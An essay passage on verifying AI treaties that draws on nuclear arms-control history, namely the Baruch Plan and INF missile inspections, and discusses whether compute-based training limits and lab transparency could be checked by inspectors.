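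Many people who write about AI treaties look to nuclear history instead, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics usually object that software is too different from warheads, but Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. She describes the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it thought the plan would make American dominance permanent. By the same reasoning, China might distrust a limit that American companies proposed and set just above the level of their own best models.

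Verification differs as well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 to scrap a class of missiles that included the SS-20. The SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, so inspectors learned to tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Neither autonomy nor danger produces a comparable physical signal that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

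Still, a limit on AI may be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons. A software update can make a piloted drone autonomous without leaving a visible trace, but training a large model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many staff who might talk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out figures the company has begun to publish, including how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work on its premises, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Inspectors could do something similar elsewhere, but only where they know someone is training a model. If Kaplan's figures mean smaller data centres can now produce models near the frontier, inspectors will have many more places to look.
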